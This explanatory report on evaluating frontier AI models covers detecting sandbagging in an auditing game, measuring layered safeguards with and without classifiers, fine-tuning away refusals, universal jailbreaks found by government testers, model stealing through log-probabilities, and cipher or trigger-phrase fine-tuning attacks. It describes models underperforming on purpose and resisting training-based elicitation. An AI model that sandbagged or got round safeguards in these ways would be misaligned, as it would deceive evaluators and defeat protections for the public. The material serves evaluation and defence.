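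The team's way of measuring gains probably inflated them too. The team tested each model after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes and kept the highest score, instead of using separate validation questions to choose the number of passes. On a test of 200 questions, luck alone could then raise the score by up to about four points on average.

### How a trusted model sets the bar

Evaluators can run the same training on a trusted model, one known to be honest, to see how large a gain to expect without sandbagging. If the trusted model gains 10 points, a 10-point gain by the suspect model is unremarkable. But the comparison only works if the two models start with similar scores. The trusted Llama model already scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, so it had almost no room to improve, and the blue team couldn't use it to judge how easily a weaker player would improve.

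A single comparison can also be badly misleading. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so the two should have responded to training in the same way. But the trusted model gained eight points on the coding test, while Yew gained nothing. The training settings differed, the demonstrations may have differed, and chance played a part. The blue team itself never got around to training Yew, and left its probability at 95%.

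It would therefore be safer to use several trusted models and repeat the training with different demonstrations. The best comparison is a model about as capable as the suspect. On the reasoning test, the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama gained two points while Cedar gained 17, a much clearer contrast than with the smaller Llama, which gained 10. The blue team did not have the larger model during the game. Taylor and colleagues think real auditors are unlikely to have an equally capable model that they know to be honest, so they may have to settle for an older or smaller one.

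### What a 10-point gain proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is sandbagging after the evaluator has seen its gain. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(H \mid G)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(G \mid H)}$$

where $S$ means that the model is sandbagging on the test, $H$ that it is honest and $G$ that the evaluator saw a particular gain. The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. If it is close to 1, the gain should hardly change anyone's mind.

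The table of gains contains 18 results from honest models, counting the two unmodified Llamas. Four of them, or 22%, were between 8 and 12 points. The four marked gains from sandbagging models were all 17 points or more, but four cases are too few to rule out smaller ones. A model that hides only a little ability might well gain about 10 points. Suppose this happens 20% of the time. An evaluator who thought there was a 10% chance of sandbagging before the training would start with odds of 1 to 9, and

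$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.20}{0.22} \approx 0.10$$

which is a probability of about 9%. The 10-point gain has left the evaluator almost exactly where they started. If half of all sandbagging models gained about 10 points, the probability would still rise only to 20%.

A larger gain is better evidence of sandbagging. None of the 18 results from honest models reached a gain of 15 points, which suggests, with 95% confidence, that honest models gain that much at most about 15% of the time. If 90% of sandbagging models do, a gain that large is at least about six times as likely from a sandbagging model as from an honest one.

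| Gain | Chance if honest | Chance if sandbagging (assumed) | Result from a 10% starting probability | Result from a 40% starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 points | 22% | 20% | 9% | 38% |
| 15 points or more | At most 15% | 90% | At least 40% | At least 80% |

The last column starts from the true share of sandbagging models in the game, two out of five. Even then, a gain of 15 points might not raise the probability of sandbagging to the 90% needed to win. If the starting probability were 10%, reaching 90% would take evidence 81 times as likely from a sandbagging model as from an honest one. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 270 results from honest models, all with gains below 15 points, to support a ratio that high.

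These figures are rough because the 18 results come from only five models, two of them nearly identical, and leave out tic-tac-toe, where honest models gained far more than 15 points. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including those from the practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method succeeds. An evaluator should replace these numbers with results from trusted models on the actual test.

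The calculation also shows what went wrong with Baobab. After the first phase, the blue team gave it a 90% probability of sandbagging on the science test, and a 10-point gain was no reason to change that. The error came earlier, when the team relied heavily on score gains from new prompts, even though honest models often gained as much from those as sandbagging models did.

Running more tests increases the risk of a false accusation. Two of the 18 results from honest models were gains of 10 points. At that rate, an evaluator who ran four tests and accused any model that gained 10 points on at least one would accuse more than a third of honest models.

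### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to explain why its score rose. In the game, one demonstration from the test itself raised both sandbagging models to at least their password-unlocked scores on every task they sandbagged. Baobab was honest, so its rise from 55% to 65% in science was a false alarm about sandbagging, but 65% is still the better estimate of its ability.

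Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into training on demonstrations from the test when they measure dangerous abilities. They also caution that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and that nobody may be able to write an ideal answer for open-ended work such as research. Every test in the game had checkable answers. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers don't always have access to training.

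Detecting sandbagging still matters because, as the AI Security Institute points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A badly chosen prompt only needs to be replaced, but sandbagging may require the developer to investigate how it arose and recheck other safety results. Training a copy of the model also doesn't remove sandbagging from the version that users get.

An evaluator can report the higher score as soon as it holds up on fresh questions. Accusing the model of sandbagging requires more evidence, such as a gain well above those of trusted models, together with written reasoning about underperforming or signs of it in the model's activations. In Cedar's case, the results from the probes and the training agreed.

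### What no gain proves

Finding no gain is evidence of honesty only if the training would have raised a sandbagging model's score. Suppose again that the starting probability of sandbagging is 10%, and that 95% of honest models gain less than 15 points. If only 10% of sandbagging models would also gain less than 15 points, a small gain lowers the probability of sandbagging to about 1%. If half of them would, the probability falls only to about 6%.

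Models built to resist training-based elicitation have succeeded in recent research, including *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Training would therefore miss some sandbagging models, and nobody knows what share it would miss among models that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it.

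The limits of this resistance can help an evaluator judge a negative result. The models that Jang and colleagues tested resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised training on correct demonstrations soon restored the ability. A flat score after reinforcement learning alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The model that Finke and colleagues tested withstood light training but not heavier training, so the length of training also matters. Very heavy training made that model incoherent, and an evaluator could learn nothing from a low score at that point about what the model had been able to do.

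Evaluators can check their training setup on a password-locked model about the same size as the suspect. If the training fails to unlock that model, its failure to raise the suspect's score means little. If the training succeeds, that is still only limited evidence that it would work on the suspect. Finke and colleagues argue that a method that works on an easily unlocked model may not work on a more capable one.

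Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Their sandbagging models may have been easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. Such a model could also perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and underperform elsewhere. But the game may have been too hard in another respect, because Cedar and Oak could underperform without first reasoning about it, whereas a real sandbagging model might have to plan in writing that an evaluator could read. Both models also came from the same Llama model, so other models might respond differently.

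For each test, a report of a negative result should therefore state whether the training used demonstrations from that test, what kind of training it was and how long it lasted. It should also list the tests for which no training took place. Oak's entry for the hacking test would have been blank, and a reader would have known not to count it as a pass.

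## Testing the safeguards themselves

Safeguards may keep users from reaching some of what a model can do. An evaluator can measure how much users can still reach by giving the same tasks to several versions of the model, each with different safeguards, and comparing the scores.

### Four scores from one set of tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful tasks with checkable answers and counts a success only when the model gives a correct, usable answer. The evaluator keeps the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the effort to get past refusals the same for every version.

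| Version | Successes | Score | Whose position it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, classifiers off | 140 | 70% | Someone who has defeated every safeguard |
| Refusal training, classifiers off | 28 | 14% | Someone who can get past the classifiers only |
| Full product | 8 | 4% | A customer |
| Fine-tuned copy, classifiers off | 152 | 76% | Someone who has the weights and can train them |

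The helpful-only model gave harmful answers on 140 of the 200 tasks, so its score of 70% estimates how often the model would do so if every safeguard failed. Refusal training stops 112 of these answers, and the classifiers stop another 20. The remaining eight get through, a rate of 4%, but with only 200 tasks the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

The evaluator made the fine-tuned copy from the refusal-trained model, so the jump from 14% to 76% means further training removes nearly all the protection in the weights. The copy also scores six points more than the helpful-only version. The gap could come from an ability that prompting missed, a skill the copy learned from the demonstrations, or chance, since the standard error of the difference is up to 4.4 points. If customers can train the model through the developer's own service, the evaluator should also test a copy with the classifiers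 on, because that is the system those customers would have.

The gaps are informative only if the helpful-only version scores fairly high. If it scored just 3%, a score of 2% for the full product would be no evidence that the safeguards work, because they would have had almost nothing to stop. The evaluator would have to count refusals and blocks instead. Separate tallies of refusals, blocks and wrong answers are useful in any case.

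Only the fine-tuned copy requires grey-box access. With a helpful-only version and a switch for the classifiers, an evaluator can run a fifth test, in which the classifiers guard the helpful-only version. Suppose 14 harmful answers get through, so the classifiers alone stop 90%. If the two safeguards failed independently, about three answers would get past both (140 × 0.2 × 0.1), but eight did. Requests that get past the refusal training are therefore more likely than others to get past the classifiers, and a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk almost threefold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this kind of correlation as the reason for training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

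All the scores have to come from the same tasks to be comparable. Without its outer safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on OpenAI's set of severe biology requests. The safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The second figure is probably lower because SecureBio used different requests and drew the line between harmful and acceptable in a different place, not because the safeguards made the model less safe.

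SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* comes closer to a layered test. OpenAI turned off its content filters and gave SecureBio a helpful-only version and a launch candidate. On a task about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, the helpful-only version succeeded in the large majority of attempts, with a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate refused the task outright, so refusal training explains the whole gap. After the limited release in June 2026, SecureBio tested the full system on different prompts, and it refused 66% of the high-risk ones. Because the prompts had changed, that figure doesn't measure how much the filters added.

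### What classifier scores add

A classifier typically blocks text that scores above a threshold. A bare "blocked" message tells the evaluator only which side of the threshold the text fell on. The score also shows how far away it was. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.7. Scores near 0 and 1 are bunched together, so distances are easier to compare after converting each score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$:

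| Harmful request | Score | Result | Distance from the threshold in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | Blocked | +3.75 |
| B | 0.71 | Blocked | +0.05 |
| C | 0.69 | Allowed | −0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | Allowed | −4.74 |

To an evaluator who sees only the results, A and B look equally safe, although a slight change of wording might get B through. C and D look like the same failure but need different repairs. The developer could catch C by lowering the threshold a little. D scores far below the threshold, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier to catch it.

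Lowering the threshold also blocks more harmless requests. If the evaluator has scores for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, a single run is enough to work out the trade at every threshold. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% |

An evaluator who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can work out only the row for 0.7, and so can't tell whether the developer chose a good threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would miss less than half as many harmful requests but block four times as many harmless ones.

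Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. In SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 99% of the harmless ones, while GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. If a million biology requests arrived and one in 1,000 were harmful, Astra would miss 171 harmful requests compared with Sol's 338, but it would refuse about 47,000 harmless ones compared with Sol's 10,000. That is about 220 extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. A developer might well accept this to prevent a biological weapon, but is unlikely to accept it to prevent mildly offensive text.

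Many products have more than one classifier. In GPT-6 Astra, fast classifiers first pick out text about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block it. If the first stage picks out 95% of harmful text and the second blocks 90% of what it receives, the two together stop 85.5%. Improving the second stage can never raise this above 95%, because the other 5% never reaches it. An evaluator therefore needs to know which stage let a request through. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which is more than a customer gets.

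The system may also change during the test. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, and an evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful requests looks like a high-risk user. The developer should exempt the test accounts or tell the evaluator when the stricter rules take effect.

### What government testers received and found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both government bodies published brief statements in September 2025. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI helped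 to identify security issues in both companies' systems. Both bodies refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings, so most of the public detail comes from the firms that built the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave both bodies. The OpenAI column below comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and covers UK AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse.

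| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded | Helpful-only versions, and a way to switch off selected safeguards |
| Unreleased safeguards | Several early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes |
| Feedback | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of its safety monitors |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules | Internal rules on biological misuse |

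Anthropic says the range of versions was useful because testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then refine it against one safeguard after another. They found several universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past safeguards on many requests without being redesigned for each one. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have fixed only that attack.

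AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses to OpenAI between May and August 2025. CAISI separately found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. When combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had AISI's tools or its exemption from account bans. By the end of testing, universal attacks on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development, so OpenAI expects that it would have banned a real attacker before they finished. That is plausible, but the tests couldn't confirm it because the bans were switched off. An evaluator with this much help should report how long each attack took to develop and how many warnings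 it caused, since the number of weaknesses found is a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

In a 2026 test, AISI took six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate external testing campaigns. But blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding a new search, and AISI never got to repeat its search on the version that OpenAI released. Evaluators should reserve some of their time for testing the final configuration.

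The biology tests of GPT-5.5 show why it helps to test a model both with and without its classifier. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but the classifier caught the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The product would have looked unsafe if evaluators had tested only the model, and testing only the full product would not have shown how much its safety depended on the classifier.

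For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the rules without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, and they had a great deal of computing power. The outside companies' failure to find jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that passes one round of testing may still fail later.

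Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined CAISI's government testing programme, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements with CAISI.

### The worst case for an open-weight model

Classifiers on a developer's servers can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without them. Users can also train away its refusals. For such a model, the fine-tuned copy is the most important of the four versions.

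OpenAI tested this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker and used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods to make copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

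They compared the copies with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields, so a copy that performed worse than o3 would probably be below that level too.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | At most a slight gain, within the margin of error |
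| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |
| Main limit | Below human experts at finding errors in lab procedures | Solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

Part of the biology gain came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the trained copy beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

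Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was already possible. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They had not given the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so the comparison understated what those models could do and overstated gpt-oss's added risk, which supports the decision. But the training dataset was small and incomplete, so a better-prepared attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than they did.

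Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in comparing a model with existing ones. Each release in a series could add only a little risk while the total rises to a dangerous level. In July 2026 AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, two levels above any model in the gpt-oss comparison. If the gap holds, open-weight models could match it in early 2027. If they did, a worst-case study's finding that a new model was level with its rivals would no longer be reassuring.

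Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Wallace and colleagues found that reducing biology data did not substantially affect gpt-oss's biology scores. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked better in open-weight protein models. It was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning. Evaluators testing a filtered model therefore also need a fine-tuned copy of it.

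### Publishing scores with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report a model's dangerous abilities without safeguards as well as how reliably the finished product refuses. Each combination calls for a different decision:

| | Product reliably refuses | Product often complies |
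|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the dangerous ability | Low risk, probably even with open weights | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Model has the dangerous ability | Possibly safe behind an interface, with well-guarded weights and no fine-tuning service until the safeguards are highly reliable | Unsafe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

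A reader needs both results to know which cell applies, but in early 2025 readers usually had only one. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave both in detail, while Anthropic reported only abilities measured with few refusals and Google reported only results with safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished products.

They illustrated the argument with four models of the time. Since they had no helpful-only versions, they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models rarely refuse. They then turned some questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two look equally risky. With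 only 39 requests, o1's true rate could be from about 4% to 27%, still well below GPT-4o's.

A model's place in the table depends on how much ability counts as too much. If the limit is 60% on the chemistry test, GPT-4o falls in the most dangerous cell, but if it is 80%, all four models count as lacking the ability. Developers should therefore publish their thresholds before they see the scores.

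One counterargument is that a developer needs only one good reason to believe a model is safe, either that it can't do harm or that it always refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing both helps with planning, because safeguards have to be ready before a more capable model needs them, and because any safeguard might fail. This reply has become stronger since 2025, because OpenAI can no longer claim that its best model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Its case for safety now rests largely on the safeguards, and readers need the model's score without them to see what would happen if they failed.

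Detailed results could also help attackers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the full methods and scores to a government institute that would write a public summary. That seems a reasonable compromise for dangerous biology. The risk of helping attackers is a less convincing reason to withhold refusal rates for harmless requests, which would be of little use to them.

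### Are fine-tuning tests fair to closed models?

Developers of closed models can object that a fine-tuned score describes a system no customer can use. If nobody outside the company can train the model, a score of 76% for a fine-tuned copy may frighten the public even though the product itself scores 4%. Companies could also be penalized for openness, since one that gave evaluators fine-tuning access would look more dangerous than a competitor that refused.

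The usual reply is that closed weights can be stolen or leaked. Bowen and colleagues point to outside attacks and to insiders, and note that a company that keeps an unprotected version for research must guard that version too. A thief would either not get the classifiers or not run them. The refusals would offer little more protection, as Wallace and colleagues reduced them to near zero on gpt-oss without harming its other abilities. OpenAI uses encryption and tighter access controls to protect GPT-6 Astra's weights, and the fine-tuned score is useful for deciding how strong such protection has to be.

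A separate reason to fine-tune is to find hidden abilities, which a sandbagging model could use after release without anyone training it. This reason doesn't apply to skills the model learned from the demonstrations.

The objection is therefore a weak reason to skip the test, though it does justify labelling the results carefully. The full product's score should matter most in deciding whether to release the model to customers, while the fine-tuned score should inform decisions about how well to guard the weights and whether to sell fine-tuning. Comparisons between companies should use the same version for each. If the helpful-only and fine-tuned scores are close, as in the example with 70% and 76%, the dispute hardly matters, because a successful jailbreak could expose almost as much ability as theft. It matters far more if the helpful-only version scores 20% and the fine-tuned copy 76%,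 because the evaluator then has to find out whether the model already had the extra ability without showing it or gained it through fine-tuning.

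## Containing the risks of the access

A fine-tuned copy like the last section's example, which completed 76% of a set of harmful tasks, would help a criminal as well as an evaluator. Researchers disagree about how much this should worry developers. Charnock and colleagues judge that AL2, the level that adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rate permission to modify a model, including by fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access they considered.

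The two views conflict less than they seem to, because RUSI's ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without the access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A developer also has to ask how likely each attack is, and how much the evaluator's access adds to what an attacker could get in other ways.

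### A fine-tuned copy in the wrong hands

Once training has removed a copy's refusals, anyone who can log in can use it, probably with the classifiers off. That includes a dishonest evaluator, a thief with an evaluator's password, or someone who finds an account that the developer forgot to close. Stolen logins are probably the most likely of these risks. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole login tokens used by a chatbot from Salesloft, a trusted supplier, and took large amounts of customer data from other companies' systems with them.

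Theft of the copy's weights adds a smaller risk, as long as they stay on the developer's servers. A thief who could reach them there could probably also reach the original model and train away its refusals. Meta took a greater risk in 2023 when it sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and they appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The danger the copy adds depends on what evaluators already have. A helpful-only version is part of AL1, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack without any fine-tuning. The copy adds much danger only if it scores far higher than the helpful-only version.

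RUSI also rates fine-tuning as high-risk for model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model. This risk hardly applies to an evaluator's copy, because the developer keeps it separate from the product and nobody else uses it.

### Leaked training data and lists of weaknesses

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and tests its safeguards accumulates dangerous material, including expert answers to harmful questions and notes on how to get past the classifiers. A leak of this material is probably the most likely harm, because a mistake is enough to cause one.

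Tlaie and Farrell sorted threats to remote evaluations by how much skill they require and how much they depend on malicious intent. An evaluator accidentally posting a password online ranks lowest on both scales, while a government breaking in to steal the weights and an attacker inferring secrets from a chip's timing or power use rank highest. Hurel and colleagues give a high rating to accidental exposure of test data and results. In one of their examples, a contractor left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to the public, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

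A list of weaknesses loses most of its value once the developer has fixed them, but expert answers about a dangerous task remain useful because someone could train an open-weight model on them years later. Evaluators therefore have a security reason, as well as a financial one, to check whether a handful of such demonstrations is enough before they commission hundreds.

### How log-probabilities reveal a model's size

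Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent the text just before it scores the next token. The last layer turns these numbers into a much longer list of scores, called logits, with one for every token in the vocabulary. In the first LLaMA models, the width was between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. If the width were only two, every set of 32,000 logits would be a mixture of the same two patterns, however varied the prompts were. Someone who saw enough sets of logits could work out how many patterns went into them, and that number is the width.

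Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this works on commercial models. With OpenAI's permission, they found the exact widths of five of its models for between $1 and $800 each. For two small older models, they recovered the whole last layer for less than $20.

The width gives a rival a rough idea of the model's total size. But the method recovers only one of the model's many layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it and no immediate practical consequences. This leak is fairly likely but would do little harm.

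The attack relied on logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. It cost a tenth as much when log-probabilities were also available. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for text they supplied in 2023. Importance sampling needs that feature, so an evaluator who wants to estimate how often rare harmful replies occur may have to request special access.

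The developer can hide the model's true width, with almost no effect on the evaluation, by adding extra dimensions to the last layer and filling them with noise too weak to affect the replies noticeably. Carlini and colleagues used this defence to make a small GPT-2 model with a width of 768 look as if it had a width of 1,024.

### Whether log-probabilities help rivals copy a model

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, training a new model on the existing one's replies. The text of a reply shows only which tokens the model drew. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) explains that the probabilities also show the model's confidence in the alternatives. In the first section's example, "Here" had a 4.2% chance of being the next token. One query with log-probabilities gives that number exactly, but estimating it from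 text with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 2,300 replies.

However, a rival doesn't need an evaluator's access to copy a model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier attacks that ordinary queries are enough to approximate a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how to approximate hidden probabilities accurately enough to rank them, by sampling the next token up to 16 times. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large numbers of automated queries. If so, DeepSeek used the interface that OpenAI sells to customers.

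Many companies have also given customers access to probabilities. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that 8 of 14 major services did so, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that services usually return them for at most 20 tokens per position. But *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many services for closed models don't show logits. The evaluator's access therefore adds most for an unreleased model, or for one whose probabilities customers can't see.

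A typical safety test is a poor way to collect training data. An evaluator who draws 500 replies to each of 313 harmful requests gets plenty of text, but on too few subjects to train a rival general-purpose model. The developer would easily notice a sudden switch to millions of varied questions.

### Harmful training jobs that look harmless

Developers who sell fine-tuning can filter the training data, but an attacker can build a dataset in which every example looks harmless by itself. The harmful material may be written in a cipher that the model learns during training, for example, or the model may learn to misbehave only after a trigger phrase. Someone who stole an evaluator's account could do the same without having to get past any filters.

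*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent built to catch such jobs before anyone uses the resulting model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data and query both the original and fine-tuned models before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues tested it on 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight harmful and five harmless, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

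| Tools available to the agent | Harmful jobs caught with 1% false alarms | Harmful jobs caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

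Adapting the requests helped so much because many of the harmful models looked safe in ordinary tests. For example, a model trained on a cipher gave harmful answers only to questions written in that cipher, which the agent could learn from a few training examples. The summaries helped the agent find a small number of harmful examples in a large dataset.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 100 audits of the five harmless models for each set of tools. A rate of 1% therefore means one false alarm, and the true rate could be about 5%. Egler and colleagues also chose the cut-off score using the same audits. In another test, a second agent reviewed ten audits and investigated further before giving a final score. With access to only the training data and both models, it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

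Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a large service. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch 56 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. A simple audit cost only about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job, but someone would have to review the flags, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, so a high risk score for it was partly justified.

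Outside evaluators often fine-tune models to remove refusals or improve performance on a dangerous task, so an agent like this would probably flag almost all of their jobs. It couldn't tell an honest evaluator from a thief using the same account. The developer could give the agent the agreed test plan and have it flag only jobs that don't match, though Egler and colleagues didn't test this.

### What the controls cost the evaluation

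Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for the contract terms and most of the procedures. Both sides should know how each control affects the test before they agree to it.

| Control | Main risk it reduces | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay on the developer's servers | Theft of the model | The evaluator has to trust that the right model is answering, and can train it only in ways the service allows |
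| Vetted staff | Deliberate misuse | Delays and a smaller choice of specialists |
| Accounts that expire | Stolen or forgotten logins | No rerun on the released version unless the contract provides for one |
| Activity logs | Misuse and copying | The developer may see the test questions |
| Deletion of fine-tuned copies | Misuse after the test | Nobody can check the results on the same copy later |
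| Rounded or limited log-probabilities | Disclosure of the model's width, and copying | Small for multiple-choice tests but severe for rare-event estimates |
| On-site work | Leaked data and logins | Travel and less flexible working time |
| Secure hardware | Theft and exposure of test questions | Engineering work and code reviews before the test can start |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. Logs can record who used the model, when and how much, without storing what they wrote. Before the developer deletes a copy, the evaluator can save the training data, settings and random seeds so someone could later train a similar one.

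One of RUSI's proposed contract terms would strictly prohibit "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation. This term needs careful wording, because a good record of a test includes every reply with its log-probabilities, which is the kind of data that distillation uses. The contract should allow the evaluator to keep this record and specify for how long.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because the developer keeps full control of its systems, but they call it "currently unfeasible". They point out that AI has no international inspection body and that governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. These obstacles affect compulsory inspections across borders, but a company can still invite evaluators in for a short visit or as embedded staff. Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

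Rounding distorts some tests more than others. Suppose the developer rounds every probability to the nearest 1%. The score on a multiple-choice question then changes by at most half a percentage point, and these errors mostly cancel out over several hundred questions. In an estimate of the rate of rare harmful replies, however, any token probability below 0.5% becomes 0. A harmful reply that the model hardly ever gives usually contains at least one such token, so the reply's weight in the estimate is also 0, and the estimated rate could fall to zero whatever the true rate is.

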